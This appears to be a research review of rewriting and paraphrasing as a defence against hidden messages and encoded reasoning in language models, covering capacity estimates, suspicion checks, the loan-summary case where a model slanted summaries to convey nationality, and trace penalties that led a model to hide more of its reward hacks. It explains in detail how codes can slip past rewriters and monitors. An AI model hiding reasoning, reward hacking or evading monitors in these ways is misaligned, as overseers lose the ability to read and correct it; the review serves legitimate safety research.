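The upper limit depends on the programs used to estimate it, and Roger and Greenblatt give reasons why it might be too high or too low. It might be too high because many of their methods need long step-by-step computations that a model can't do while choosing a single word. A model might also have to invent a code from scratch if developers kept research on the subject out of its training data. The limit might be too low because a model trained with a great deal of reinforcement learning might discover regularities in language that no human designer knows about.

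A follow-up from December 2023, *Some negative steganography results*, tested whether reward alone would teach models to hide a single bit. In the first experiment, a model wrote reviews and earned reward if a second model could tell which of two colours it had in mind. In the second, GPT-3.5 answered users' questions, and the researchers repeatedly retrained it on answers that contained no obvious hint of the user's age but still let a classifier tell whether the user was young or old. Neither the second model nor the classifier ever did significantly better than guessing. When the researchers allowed obvious hints in the second experiment, the classifier's accuracy rose above 70%, so the training method could work.

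These experiments took a few days and used a weak form of reinforcement learning, and Roger, who wrote them up, warned against reading much into them. They no longer support much optimism about hidden messages, because Roger added a note in October 2024 about positive results from a similar set-up, and the models that Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel trained in 2026 learned to pass messages easily. Hidden reasoning was much harder for those models, which favours the optimistic view.

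The tests of the rewriter also didn't match the defence, which calls for a rewriter weaker than the writer. The watermarks needed access to the writing model's word probabilities, which OpenAI didn't provide, so Llama 2 7B wrote those answers and GPT-3.5-Turbo, a larger model, rewrote them. Roger later proposed a test for encoded reasoning that trains one copy of a model on original traces and another on paraphrased ones. Anwar and colleagues object that this test relies on paraphrasing to remove every kind of code, which the milder paraphraser they tried failed to do.

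### What a few bits can do

At 3 bits per kilobyte, a 10-kilobyte trace of about 1,700 words could carry 30 hidden bits, which is very little space for working things out. Someone who multiplies two four-digit numbers on paper writes down four intermediate products of up to five digits each. Storing 20 digits takes about 66 bits, so a model would need about 22 kilobytes of rewritten text to hide the intermediate products of one multiplication.

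Thirty bits are more useful if the model only has to store a conclusion, because they are enough to pick one item from a list of a billion. In the demonstration by Roger and Greenblatt, the hidden step was one of 18 election years, which takes only 4.2 bits. Using it raised the share of answers that matched the user's political views from 54% to 80%. Even fewer bits could have been enough, since the model ultimately only needed to distinguish liberal users from conservative ones. A rewriter would probably have disrupted this code, because the similar opening-sentence method in the main experiment transmitted no more than one of its four bits. But a limit of 3 bits per kilobyte is a better argument against long hidden calculations than against one decisive hidden step.

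A low average can also come from messages that usually fail but occasionally arrive whole. By the formula above, a 30-bit message that survives intact 8% of the time counts as 2 bits per answer. Hidden reasoning that relied on a chain of such messages would rarely work. If it needed three in a row, all three would survive about once in 2,000 attempts. A sender that can keep resending a single message would do better, because the whole message would get through about once in every 12 or 13 answers.

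How low the capacity has to be therefore depends on what the hidden information is for. In a post that accompanied the study, Roger and Greenblatt suggest measuring this directly. A developer would train models to do the dangerous task while exchanging as few bits as possible in ordinary, unrewritten text. If the models still failed after exchanging a million bits, and a rewriter would let through a million hidden bits in a year, the developer would have some evidence that a year of hidden communication wasn't enough for the task. The method depends on the models trying their best, and Roger and Greenblatt concede that a much stronger model with aims of its own might not.

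They also offer a rougher calculation. If text can carry 2 hidden bits per kilobyte and a model can read at most 100 kilobytes at once, its input can hold at most 200 hidden bits, or about 25 characters. That should rule out any attack that takes more than 200 bits to explain, such as a complicated way of exploiting flaws in an operating system.

Models now read far more than 100 kilobytes. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models accept up to 1.05 million tokens and Anthropic's Claude models up to a million. At about four characters per token, a million tokens is 4 megabytes of text. The same density would allow 8,000 hidden bits, or about a thousand characters, enough for a paragraph of instructions. A developer could still limit how much text a model sees, as the original calculation assumed, but would lose some of the usefulness of a long context.

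A single bit of hidden information can be enough if several copies of a model already have the same plan and are only waiting to learn whether to begin. Roger and Greenblatt say that low capacity isn't sufficient for safety in that case, and they don't claim to cover it. They note that mistakes would be risky for the models, because a copy that mistakenly read the signal as a go-ahead might misbehave openly, which could lead to retraining. But the models could reduce that risk by repeating the signal across many answers. The usual check on answer quality may not help either, since the signal could arrive before anyone had judged the answer containing it.

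The argument also doesn't cover very short reasoning, because a rewriter needs a passage with a clear beginning and end, and restating a few words at a time looks difficult. Roger and Greenblatt suggest dividing a problem into separate parts, each with its own piece of reasoning, and paraphrasing each piece before another copy of the model uses it.

### Conspicuous strings and the suspicion check

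Some of the messages that survived rewriting best were arbitrary strings of letters and digits in plain view, which the writing model presented as acronyms or names. A paraphraser that mistakes such a string for a real name will copy it, because names are part of the content.

Roger and Greenblatt give a simple estimate of how much gets through in this way. Suppose the string carries *n* bits, and the rewriter and the receiver each have a probability *q* of recognising it as a message. The message gets through if the receiver recognises it and the rewriter doesn't. If the two are independent, this happens with probability q(1 − q), so the capacity is approximately

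C ≈ nq(1 − q)

With 30 bits and *q* = 0.1, this gives 30 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 2.7 bits per answer, even though the receiver misses nine messages in ten. Making both models better at detecting messages makes the problem worse at first, because the capacity rises to 7.5 bits at *q* = 0.5 and returns to 2.7 bits only at *q* = 0.9.

Independence is a strong assumption. If the receiver and the rewriter are similar models, they will tend to detect the same strings, so the rewriter will remove many that the receiver could have used. A receiver that has the exact location of each string will find every one the rewriter misses, which makes the capacity n(1 − q), where *q* refers to the rewriter alone. With 30-bit strings, a rewriter that catches 90% of them leaves 3 bits per answer, and one that catches 99% leaves 0.3.

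Because a rewriter has to be so reliable to stop long strings, Roger and Greenblatt added a check for suspicious text. GPT-3.5-Turbo read each question and answer and scored how likely it seemed that part of the answer was there to carry a message. Answers that scored in the upper half of the scale incurred a penalty, which is meant to teach a model in training to avoid odd strings by reducing its reward for writing them. The check ruled out the most blatant use of strings, and the figure of 3 bits per kilobyte assumes that developers combine the check with the context-aware paraphraser.

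The check worked less well when the writer hid strings only in answers that would pass it. The writer still got an average of 2 bits per answer through the rewriter, with no suspicion penalty and only a small loss of quality. (GPT-3.5-Turbo was both writer and rewriter in this test.) In the examples that Roger and Greenblatt print, the string has a legitimate purpose. One is a password that the user had asked for, and another is the name of an invented town in a story. The check is unlikely to flag such strings, and a rewriter that replaced them would change the answer's content.

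### A rewriter weak enough to trust

The rewriter must be too weak to read the code but understand the text well enough to restate it correctly. Roger and Greenblatt believe one model can meet both requirements, because restating an answer is often easier than producing it. Their mathematics results support this for GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4, which were one generation apart.

The smaller commercial models that Tailor and colleagues tested differed widely in their ability to recover hidden messages, so a low price or a small size doesn't show that a rewriter is weak enough. Claude Haiku 5.5 is cheap beside Anthropic's largest models but far more capable than GPT-3.5-Turbo, so the favourable price comparison above doesn't show whether a developer could trust it. A developer could test a candidate rewriter by explaining a code to it and checking whether it can then read messages in that code.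 If it couldn't, that would be reassuring, but only about the codes that the developer had thought to try.

In 2025, even strong models might have passed a test of this kind without the explanation. Zolkowski and colleagues report in *Early Signs of Steganographic Capabilities in Frontier LLMs* that the models they tested couldn't get short hidden messages past a monitor under standard conditions, although some succeeded with extra help. If most models are too weak to use hidden codes, a developer can choose a rewriter only slightly less capable than the writer.

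That choice narrows as models improve. Suppose that models above a certain level of ability can read hidden codes and those below it can't. The best trustworthy rewriter then stays at that level while the writers improve. A rewriter several generations behind would meet more passages that it didn't understand. Copying them would preserve any hidden information, and rewording them might introduce errors. Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising writers for text that is hard to paraphrase, but this might discourage more of a writer's useful work the further ahead it is.

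A stronger writer also makes the measured capacity less reliable as an upper limit, because its codes may be better than any the researchers built by hand. Roger and Greenblatt say their method can't predict how much quality would be lost across a wide gap in ability. They also point out that the defence only works while models do their important thinking and communicating in text. If models came to reason much better in internal numerical states that can't be read as words, restricting them to text would reduce their ability more, and a rewriter would have nothing to restate in a system that didn't use text.

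## The case that a faithful rewrite keeps whatever the content carries

The measured limit of 3 bits per kilobyte depends on which codes Roger and Greenblatt thought to build. The main argument against relying on rewriting, which needs no measurement, is that rewriting that preserves all of a text's content also preserves any message the writer encoded in that content, and more faithful rewriting does so more reliably.

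### Meaning and wording

Suppose someone asks a model to recommend a restaurant. Eight restaurants would suit equally well, and the model has four natural ways to phrase the recommendation. If it makes both choices at random, the restaurant accounts for log₂ 8 = 3 bits of uncertainty and the phrasing for log₂ 4 = 2 bits, for a total of 5 bits.

In general, write X for the text and S for its meaning. If the text fixes the meaning, so that nobody can read the same text in two ways, then

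H(X) = H(S) + H(X | S)

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about what the text will say, and the second is the uncertainty that remains about how it will say it. The formula holds because learning both the text and its meaning removes the same total uncertainty in either order. Learning the text first removes H(X) bits and leaves no uncertainty about the meaning. Learning the meaning first removes H(S) bits, and learning the text then removes the other H(X | S).

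Information about a hidden message M splits in the same manner:

I(M; X) = I(M; S) + I(M; X | S)

A lossless rewrite Y has the same meaning as X, so anyone who reads Y can work out S, along with whatever S reveals about the message. The data-processing inequality supplies the other limit, which gives

I(M; S) ≤ I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; X)

A rewriter reaches the lower limit if its wording doesn't depend on the original wording. In the restaurant example, it removes the 2 bits in the phrasing and leaves the 3 bits in the choice of restaurant. To remove any of those 3 bits, it would have to change the recommendation. Anwar and colleagues conclude that a lossless paraphraser preserves this kind of signal by definition.

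The formula also allows for an exception, since a writer could make the message depend on meaning and wording together, so that neither reveals anything alone. I(M; S) is then zero, and a lossless rewrite can destroy the whole message.

How much a writer can hide in the meaning depends on the request. Asking for the capital of France leaves almost no freedom in the correct answer, while asking for a story leaves a great deal. Anwar and colleagues point out that mathematical working offers less freedom than a loan summary but still some, since the writer can choose which approach to try first.

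Meaning could carry a significant amount of hidden information even if it accounted for only a small share of a text's variability. Roger and Greenblatt examined ordinary model answers and found more than 600 bits of randomness per kilobyte, counting meaning and wording together. If only 1% of that randomness was in the meaning, a writer that could use all of that 1% could hide 6 bits per kilobyte, twice the limit they measured after paraphrasing.

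### Choices that are hard to rewrite

Many choices change what a text says, even when other options would work just as well. For example, a cryptographic program may need a large prime number. There are roughly 2¹⁰¹³ primes that are 1,024 binary digits long, and most would suit the program, so a free choice among them can carry about 1,013 bits. If a rewriter changes a few digits, the result will almost never be prime, and if it substitutes a new prime, it also has to update every other value in the program that depends on the old one.

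The order of two function calls can hide only one bit, but it can be just as hard to change. A program might load its settings and then open a log file. If the settings specify where the log file is, only that order works. Otherwise either order works, and the writer can use the order as a signal. The two lines of code may look identical in both cases, so the rewriter has to find out what each call does.

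Examples in prose have similar dependencies. An explanation of natural selection might use moths, finches or bacteria. A rewriter that replaces the moths with finches also has to replace the sooty trees, the dates and the places, and get the facts about finches right.

In all these cases the rewriter sees only the option that the writer picked. To establish that the choice was free, it has to work out that another option would also have succeeded, which can take as much understanding as writing the text. Using a weak rewriter assumes that restating a text is easier than producing it, because the original supplies the answer. That assumption is weaker here, since the original doesn't supply the alternatives.

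Suppose a program has ten places where the order of two calls is free and ten where it is fixed. A rewriter judges each place correctly 80% of the time, and picks the order at random wherever it judges the order to be free. On average it misses two of the free places, which leaves 2 bits of capacity. It also picks at random in two of the fixed places and gets the order wrong in half of them, which introduces one bug. A more cautious rewriter would introduce fewer bugs but leave more capacity, and reducing both would require better judgement.

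Roger and Greenblatt suggest penalising unusual choices, which works best where there is an obvious standard option, as with primes. It makes less sense to require a model to always recommend the same restaurant.

### The loan summaries

Training has produced a signal of this kind without anyone teaching the model a code. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash to process invented loan applications in two steps. The model first summarised the relevant factors, then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. A second model scored each summary for any mention or hint of the applicant's nationality, and higher scores reduced the reward.

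The researchers constructed the data so that a model could score higher by using nationality. They accepted applicants whose income exceeded their expenses, reversed a random 30% of these decisions, and then made every accepted applicant Welsh and every rejected one English. The finances therefore predicted the right decision 70% of the time, and nationality predicted it every time. Each decision earned +1 if it was right and −1 if it was wrong, so a model that ignored nationality could average at most 0.4.

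Ordinary reinforcement learning produced models that scored above 0.4, while the penalties for mentioning nationality stayed close to zero. When the researchers then changed only the nationality on each application, the models' scores fell sharply, which shows that nationality was affecting the decisions.

Nationality could affect the second step only through the summary, and the model conveyed it by slanting the summary. One applicant was a teacher who earned $61,468 a year and spent $61,113. When the application described her as Welsh, the model wrote that she had a very low debt-to-income ratio. When it described her as English, the model wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income and needed careful consideration. In other summaries, the model made an applicant look worse by noting that the application gave no credit history or loan purpose, though none of the applications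 did.

Farquhar and colleagues didn't test a separate rewriter, but a lossless one would have had to keep the slant. The summary includes the claim that an applicant has very little disposable income, so a paraphraser that dropped that claim would be leaving out content.

The penalty for mentioning nationality doesn't seem to have caused the slant. In one experiment the researchers accidentally reversed it, so that the model earned more for mentioning nationality. The model still left nationality out and still conveyed it through the slant. They think this happened because the model already tended not to mention nationality before the training began. If so, a model can develop a content signal without any pressure to conceal one, as long as the signal improves its results. (Few real tasks would reward it as consistently as this one did, with nationality predicting every decision.)

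MONA, the method that gives the study its name, removes the reward for such a signal without altering the text. It rewards each step for its own quality and for how useful an overseer expects it to be, regardless of how later steps turn out. The summary step therefore gets no reward for a successful decision. Models trained with MONA scored about 0.4, and changing the applicant's nationality made no difference to their decisions.

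### Whether a monitor can read the signal

A signal that survives paraphrasing may be visible to anyone who reads the text. A human loan officer who read that an applicant had very little disposable income would also lean towards rejection. If the signal affects every reader the same way, a developer can look for it with a monitor and needs a rewriter less.

Anwar and colleagues tested this by repeating the loan experiment with Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model. It didn't develop the slant by itself, so for the first 1,000 training steps they rewarded it directly for a positive tone about Welsh applicants and a negative tone about English ones. They then trained it for another 2,000 steps in much the same way as Farquhar and colleagues had trained theirs. It then made the right decision about 90% of the time, compared with the 70% possible from the finances alone.

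Given the resulting summaries, the trained model and the original, untrained one both made the right decision about 88% of the time. The untrained model gained more from the summaries, because it had done worse without them. The trained model therefore had no advantage as a reader, and the steganographic gap, which measures that advantage, was negative.

An experiment by Farquhar and colleagues supports the same conclusion. They rewarded the summary step according to the decisions that an unchanged copy of Gemini made from the summaries. Again, the model being trained learned to slant its summaries. The unchanged copy had never learned a code, so the slant must have influenced it as it would any other reader.

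But a model can follow the slant without being able to identify the reason for it. Anwar and colleagues tested whether the two models could identify the applicant's nationality from the summary, and they were right 44% and 46% of the time, no better than chance. A monitor reading one of these summaries could detect that it was harsh, but not that nationality was the reason. To find that out, a developer would have to compare summaries of applicants who differed only in nationality, as Farquhar and colleagues did.

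The reply also fails if the writer and the receiver have privately agreed what a piece of content stands for. Suppose recommending an Italian restaurant means yes and recommending a Thai one means no. A monitor can understand the recommendation and still have no way of knowing that it answers a different question.

Something similar may have happened in the original loan experiment. At various points in training, Farquhar and colleagues had an unchanged copy of Gemini make decisions from the summaries, and compared its scores with those of the model being trained. The trained model had only a small advantage early on, but by the end the advantage was about half of its score. They infer that the model first learned a slant that any reader would follow, and later a version that it could decode better itself but that was less useful to an ordinary model.

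The size of the advantage is weaker evidence than it looks, because the models trained with MONA had a similar advantage over the unchanged copy even though nationality had no effect on their decisions. They had become better at judging neutral summaries. Some of the growth under ordinary training could have the same cause.

Anwar and colleagues accept the two-stage account and say that their training reached only the first stage because it became unstable when they continued. Their result therefore applies to a slant that anyone can still read. In a separate test, they taught a model to treat favourable or unfavourable comments about education and occupation as a sign of nationality, and it then made the right decision every time. A model trained on ordinary summaries was right 72% of the time, little better than its 68% on summaries with no signal. The signal survived both paraphrasers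 they tried.

The second model had learned to decide from ordinary summaries and had not learned how much those comments mattered. A monitor with some examples of the code might have done better. But if the writer and the receiver share a secret random key, the writer can encrypt the message before hiding it, and even a more capable monitor won't be able to read it. Anwar and colleagues prove that a shared key can defeat their own measure. For any finite list of tasks on which an auditor compares the two readers, a writer with a key can hide a message that gives the receiver no advantage on those tasks but does on some other task.

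### How much the meaning can hold

How much information a writer can hide in the meaning depends on how finely the receiver distinguishes between meanings. *An Information-Theoretic Analysis of Information Hiding in Semantic Communication* (Huo and Xiang, 2026) studies this mathematically. Semantic communication is a branch of engineering that aims to deliver the meaning of a signal without necessarily reproducing its exact symbols.

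In their model, each meaning has its own set of interchangeable symbols, and no symbol belongs to two sets, so the text fixes the meaning, as assumed before. The hider starts with an innocent sequence of meanings and alters it to carry a message. A fixed random process then picks a symbol for each meaning, so the choice among synonyms carries nothing. An attacker, who corresponds to the rewriter, changes the symbols without knowing the secret that the hider and receiver share. The receiver converts the changed symbols back into meanings and tries to recover the message.

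Both sides work under limits. The hider may change the symbols and the meanings of the innocent signal only so much, since larger changes would be noticeable or would spoil what the signal says. The attacker has a similar pair of limits, one on how much it changes the symbols and one on how much it changes the meanings. The capacity, in bits per symbol, is

C = max min [ I(U; S′ | K) − I(U; S₀ | K) ]

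Here U is the coded signal that the hider designs, K is the shared secret, S₀ is the innocent sequence of meanings and S′ is the sequence that the receiver recovers after the attack. The first term is how much the receiver can learn about the coded signal, and the second is how much is lost by fitting that signal to the innocent content. The hider first chooses a strategy to make the bracket as large as possible, and the attacker then chooses the permitted attack that makes it as small as possible. A developer who trains the rewriter after the writer's training has ended also chooses second, as the attacker does.

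A lossless rewriter is an attacker that may not change any meaning, so the receiver recovers the meanings the hider sent even if the symbols change. If S is the sequence of meanings the hider sent, the capacity is the largest value of H(S | S₀, K) that the hider's limits allow. It depends only on how much the hider can vary the meaning, not on the attacker. If the hider may replace one restaurant with any of eight, the capacity is 3 bits, as before.

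Hiding information in meanings rather than symbols protects it from synonym substitution, but Huo and Xiang show that this doesn't guarantee a higher capacity. They derive a lower and an upper bound on the capacity of meanings. The capacity in the older theory, which considers only symbols, lies between the same two bounds, so either capacity can be the larger. If the comparison allows no extra tolerance for changes in meaning, the capacity of meanings can't exceed that of symbols.

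Meanings can carry less information than symbols because several symbols can share one meaning. If the receiver can tell all eight restaurants apart, the choice carries 3 bits. If it registers only the cuisine, and there are four cuisines with two restaurants each, the choice carries 2 bits. The numerical examples by Huo and Xiang show this loss, and also show that the two theories give the same result when every meaning has exactly one symbol.

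Ordinary language fits this model only loosely. The model treats each position separately, but whether two words are synonyms depends on the context, and early choices in a text restrict later ones. The theory therefore doesn't give the number of bits that can be hidden in the meaning of a kilobyte of prose.

A developer could leave less room for a hidden message by having the rewriter treat some differences in content as unimportant. In the loan case, the rewriter could keep the applicant's income and expenses and delete the comments about them. This would remove the slant, but also any comment that gave the lender a useful warning.

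A developer can instruct a rewriter of this kind to target a particular feature. Zhou and May (2026), in *Conceptual Steganography*, found that signals carried by the reasoning itself outlasted ordinary paraphrasing but became much weaker when the rewriter was told what to make uniform. To give such instructions, the developer must first identify or guess which feature carries the signal. Making many features uniform as a precaution would cover more possibilities, but it could also remove information that the text's honest readers need.

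## The case for rewriting during training, and whether models adapt to it

A rewriter added after training must handle habits the model has already formed. The argument for adding it during training is that a model is unlikely to keep a habit that lowers its reward. If private shorthand never helps the model while it is learning, the developer may not have to find and remove it later.

### The training loop

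The model works on a problem, and the rewriter restates each passage of reasoning before the model continues. A program checks the final answer and assigns a reward, and the training algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the passages it wrote in successful attempts. The rewriter is not trained, because the two models might develop a code together if both learned from the same rewards.

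Suppose the model starts using an abbreviation of its own for a complicated step. Without a rewriter this works, because the same model writes the abbreviation and reads it. A rewriter that doesn't understand the abbreviation may drop it or guess its meaning wrongly, and the model then has to continue with a step missing. Schulz expects the lost reward to push the model towards text that the rewriter can understand. (If the rewriter just copies abbreviations it doesn't recognise, there is no such push.)

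How strong the push is depends on how often the shorthand gets through. Write L for the model's chance of success when it reasons in plain language, P for its chance when it uses shorthand that survives, and B for its chance when the rewriter destroys the shorthand. If shorthand survives with probability *s*, it earns more than plain language only if

s > (L − B) / (P − B)

If a model solves 80% of problems using plain language (L), 84% using shorthand that survives rewriting (P), and 40% when rewriting destroys the shorthand (B), then shorthand has to survive about 91% of the time to be worth using. If it survives half the time, the model solves only 62% of problems, and training favours plain language. Without a rewriter, shorthand always survives (*s* = 1), so training favours shorthand.

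More useful shorthand is harder to deter. If P were 95%, surviving 73% of the time would be enough. Private notation seems to help models. *Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Jiao, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) cites analyses that attribute part of the gains from reinforcement learning to the places where the trained model's word choices differ most from the original model's. It also mentions that GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, solves games in the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark while planning in an algebraic shorthand it invented.

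Ordinary training does little to keep reasoning readable. Schulz points out that rewards for correct answers don't depend on readability, and that developers have a reason to penalise long traces, which are expensive. Many developers also penalise a model for moving too far from the word probabilities it had before reinforcement learning. Schulz thinks this penalty may limit obvious drift but make concealment more likely, since a code inside conventional prose would escape it. A rewriter could counter both drift and concealment, because it garbles a dialect it can't follow and may also scramble a code it doesn't notice.

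### Penalising what the trace says

A developer could subtract reward whenever a model's reasoning trace contains a plan to cheat. The model can then avoid the penalty either by no longer cheating or by leaving the plan out of the trace. If cheating still earns reward, cheating without writing down the plan earns more than not cheating.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a case where this happened by accident. A penalty for reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in the grading instead of doing the task, also applied to a model's written reasoning. The run was small and not part of any production model. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the results. By the end of training, words associated with hacking appeared 61% less often, but solution features associated with hacking were 26% more common. The share of hacks the model didn't mention rose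 from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those features are a fair guide to the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start there were 126 at the end, and the number of silent ones rose from 11 to 46. In a comparable run where the grading had no access to the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably made the model mention its hacks less often.

Rewriting alone doesn't give a model an incentive to hide its plans. If the model writes that it will exploit a flaw in the tests, a faithful rewriter keeps the statement, so a monitor can still read it. The plan also works as well as before, so the model gains nothing by hiding it. But a rewriter can't reveal a hack that the model carries out without writing about it, and it doesn't make hacking less rewarding, so the developer still has to fix the grading.

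Penalties on the final answer can also change the reasoning, and Schulz describes two ways this can happen. The answer usually resembles the reasoning before it, so a model that avoids a subject in its answers may start to avoid it in its reasoning too. The same network also writes both, so training on one changes the other. Daniel Kokotajlo has proposed using separate networks instead. One network writes the reasoning, a frozen paraphraser produces several versions of it, and another network reads the question and one version and writes the answer. Pressure to make the answer sound acceptable then doesn't directly change the reasoning network, although that network still learns from whether the answers succeed.

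### Codes that survive the rewriter

The reward that favours plain language over fragile shorthand also favours any code that reliably survives rewriting. A frozen rewriter misses the same things in every attempt, so a model has many chances to come across them. Schulz reports that Mathew and colleagues (2024) found that two models under enough training pressure could still collude through a paraphraser meant to stop them. In *Despite Instructions*, Dineen, Ren and colleagues (2026) found that rewriting disrupted communication that agents had already established. However, agents whose messages were rewritten from the start could still learn to communicate without any change to their weights.

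In both studies, the models did better if hidden information got through. But a model that solves mathematics problems can already reason in plain language, so it would benefit from learning a code only if the code worked better. Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel found that models mostly struggled to learn hidden reasoning even without a rewriter, so such a code is less likely to emerge by chance.

This argument for rewriting assumes that plain language goes unpunished. Suppose the developer also penalises some of the content of the plain reasoning, by an average equivalent to 30 percentage points of success, and that shorthand escapes the penalty. L then drops from 80% to 50%, and shorthand is worth using even if it survives only 23% of the time. A rewriter that destroyed three quarters of the shorthand would leave 25% intact, so it would no longer deter its use. Combining a rewriter with a penalty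 on the trace may therefore protect less well than the rewriter alone.

Schulz suggests training a model without a rewriter and adding one only when the model is deployed. If performance doesn't fall when the rewriter is added, that is some evidence that the model isn't relying on encoded reasoning. If training without a rewriter does produce encoded reasoning, Schulz suggests training with one rewriter and deploying with another that is as different as possible, in the hope that the second will remove codes adapted to the first. Roger and Greenblatt propose training the rewriter after the writer for a similar reason, since the writer can't adapt during training to a rewriter that doesn't exist yet.

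Changing rewriters helps only if the new one removes information that the old one leaves in. A paraphraser and a round-trip translator treat grammar differently, but both normally keep names, figures and the order of the argument, so a code in any of those could survive both. An agent that remembers earlier exchanges might also start adapting to the new rewriter immediately. A fall in accuracy after the change would be hard to interpret, because the new rewriter might make more mistakes.

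Developers could also pick a rewriter at random from a varied group for each training problem. A code that survives only one of three rewriters would then survive a third of the time. That is far below the 91% needed when the developer doesn't penalise plain language, but above the 23% needed when the developer does.

### Letting a weaker model write some of the words

In *Tandem Training for Language Models*, West, Anderson and colleagues (2025) use a second, usually weaker model to keep reasoning readable, but have it write part of the solution instead of restating it. They call the model being trained the senior and the second model, which is frozen, the junior. A coin toss decides which model writes each word. The senior earns reward only if the joint solution reaches the right answer, so it benefits from writing text that the junior can continue without ruining the attempt. After training,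 the senior works alone.

In the main experiment, both models came from the Llama 2 7B family and solved problems from GSM8K, a standard collection of school mathematics problems. The senior had learned from the collection's solutions, which repeat each calculation inside special brackets. It solved 39% of the test problems, and the junior, which didn't use the brackets, solved 24%. The share of the senior's answers containing the brackets fell from 99% to zero after 20 updates of tandem training, and the senior still solved 33% of the problems.

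To check that working with the junior had caused the change, West and colleagues trained the senior alone with the same reinforcement learning method. The brackets remained in 99% of its answers. Its accuracy also fell, from 40% to 34%, so the simple training method probably caused much of the accuracy loss. That method used only correct solutions, which come disproportionately from easy problems. When the researchers also used failed attempts and gave less weight to the junior's words, accuracy fell much less and the brackets still disappeared.

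An English-speaking senior switched to the junior's language within 50 updates when the junior was prompted in German, French or Serbian, and within 80 when it was prompted in Bulgarian. The training algorithm had no explicit instruction to remove brackets or change languages. This is an advantage over rewarding readable text directly, which requires the developer to define readability in advance.

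Jiao and colleagues tested the method on harder mathematics with Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a small open model. The senior and junior began as identical copies, and reinforcement learning updated only the senior, using only the words the senior had written. In the evaluation, the two models took turns writing one reasoning step each. The table gives the percentage of problems solved at least once in four attempts, averaged over four sets of competition problems. Each score is uncertain by about two percentage points.

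| Training method | Senior alone | Taking turns with the junior | Share of solo score kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 55.6% | 52.4% | 94.3% |
| The same, with a strong penalty for drifting from the junior's word probabilities | 50.2% | 49.2% | 98.0% |
| Tandem training | 54.9% | 54.7% | 99.8% |

The strong penalty made the senior easier to work with but lowered its score by about five points when it worked alone, while tandem training lowered it by less than one. The senior's reasoning was easier for the junior to predict after tandem training, with 8.6% less surprise per token than after ordinary training. Tandem training took 9.4 hours, compared with 7.8 for ordinary training. The difference in compatibility was modest, since the senior kept 94.3% of its score even after ordinary training.

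Jiao and colleagues warn that a successful joint solution doesn't prove that the junior understood the senior. The two models might have divided the work, corrected each other's mistakes or reasoned partly independently. The choice of junior also matters, because one that starts as a copy of the senior may be able to continue reasoning that people can't follow.

Neither experiment tested hidden messages. The brackets and the changes of language were harmless and in plain view. In tandem training, the senior also reads its own words back unchanged, whereas a rewriter would have reworded them. The junior writes about half the words, which would interrupt a code, but the senior could still keep some information in its own half. The results are therefore good evidence that this kind of training can stop a model from drifting into private jargon, but much weaker evidence that it would stop deliberate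 concealment.

A model can also avoid handoffs if it controls when they happen. Jiao and colleagues point out that if the models switched only at the ends of sentences, the senior could keep control by never ending one. They therefore switched at word boundaries during training, which a model can't easily avoid while writing fluently. A passage-by-passage rewriter might have the same problem if the writer decided where a passage ended.

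Schulz describes a related proposal by Caleb Biddulph in which the model in training starts the reasoning and a frozen model takes over at a random point. The training algorithm credits the model in training only for the last step it wrote before the handover. Since the frozen model is the next to use that step, the model in training gets no credit for notes that only it can read. This restriction might slow learning, because the algorithm ignores the earlier steps.

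### Rewriting data that another model learns from

Developers often train one model, the student, on text written by another, the teacher. They can rewrite the text before training to guard against subliminal learning, in which the student picks up the teacher's traits from text that doesn't mention them. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated this effect in 2025. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment, in which the researchers told a teacher model that it loved owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They removed any output that referred to the trait and trained a copy of the same underlying model on the rest. The student then named the owl as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before. Teachers trained to behave badly in general also passed on that behaviour through numbers, even after the researchers had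 removed numbers with negative associations.

The student can pick up the teacher's bias without decoding anything. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026) propose in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* that the bias slightly changes which outputs the teacher prefers, and that each training example then moves the student a little towards the same bias. A signal spread this thinly over thousands of examples could still affect the student even if a rewriter removed most of it from each one.

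The effect is strongest when the teacher and student share a base model, although *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that traits can pass between different models if the questions cover a wide range of subjects. Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a common training method that adjusts a small set of added weights, and focuses on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

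Paraphrasing can't remove much hidden information from the number lists in the original experiment, because a rewriter that preserves all the content would have to copy the numbers. Ordinary prose leaves more room for rewording, but the experiments on prose have changed different parts of the data and so tested different things.

*Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) refers to earlier work in which paraphrasing only the teacher's questions, or mixing data from several teachers, could reduce the transfer. Yanagisawa, Gho and colleagues got a less encouraging result in *On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026). They told teachers to favour an animal, had them write out solutions to GSM8K problems, and removed solutions that mentioned the animal or reached the wrong answer. Across five open models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters,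 training on the remaining solutions raised the student's average probability of naming the animal by 3.3 percentage points, while solutions from a neutral teacher lowered it by 0.2 points. The largest average rise was 13.3 points, for Gemma 3 4B.

When Yanagisawa and colleagues paraphrased the questions, students still picked up the trait in many of the combinations of model and animal they tried. Paraphrasing the questions is therefore an unreliable defence, but the researchers left the solutions exactly as the biased teacher had written them, so they didn't test whether rewriting the solutions would remove the signal. They also found that a trait could appear during training and fade before the end, so testing only the finished student can miss it.

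*Phantom Transfer* (Draganov, Dur and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of the actual defence. It reports that traits could still reach the student after a different model had paraphrased every answer in the training data. This may be partly because the content carried the trait. Gisler and colleagues note that in earlier work from the same group, the answers kept associations with the trait even after filtering. A faithful paraphrase would preserve those associations, just as paraphrasing preserved the slant in the loan summaries.

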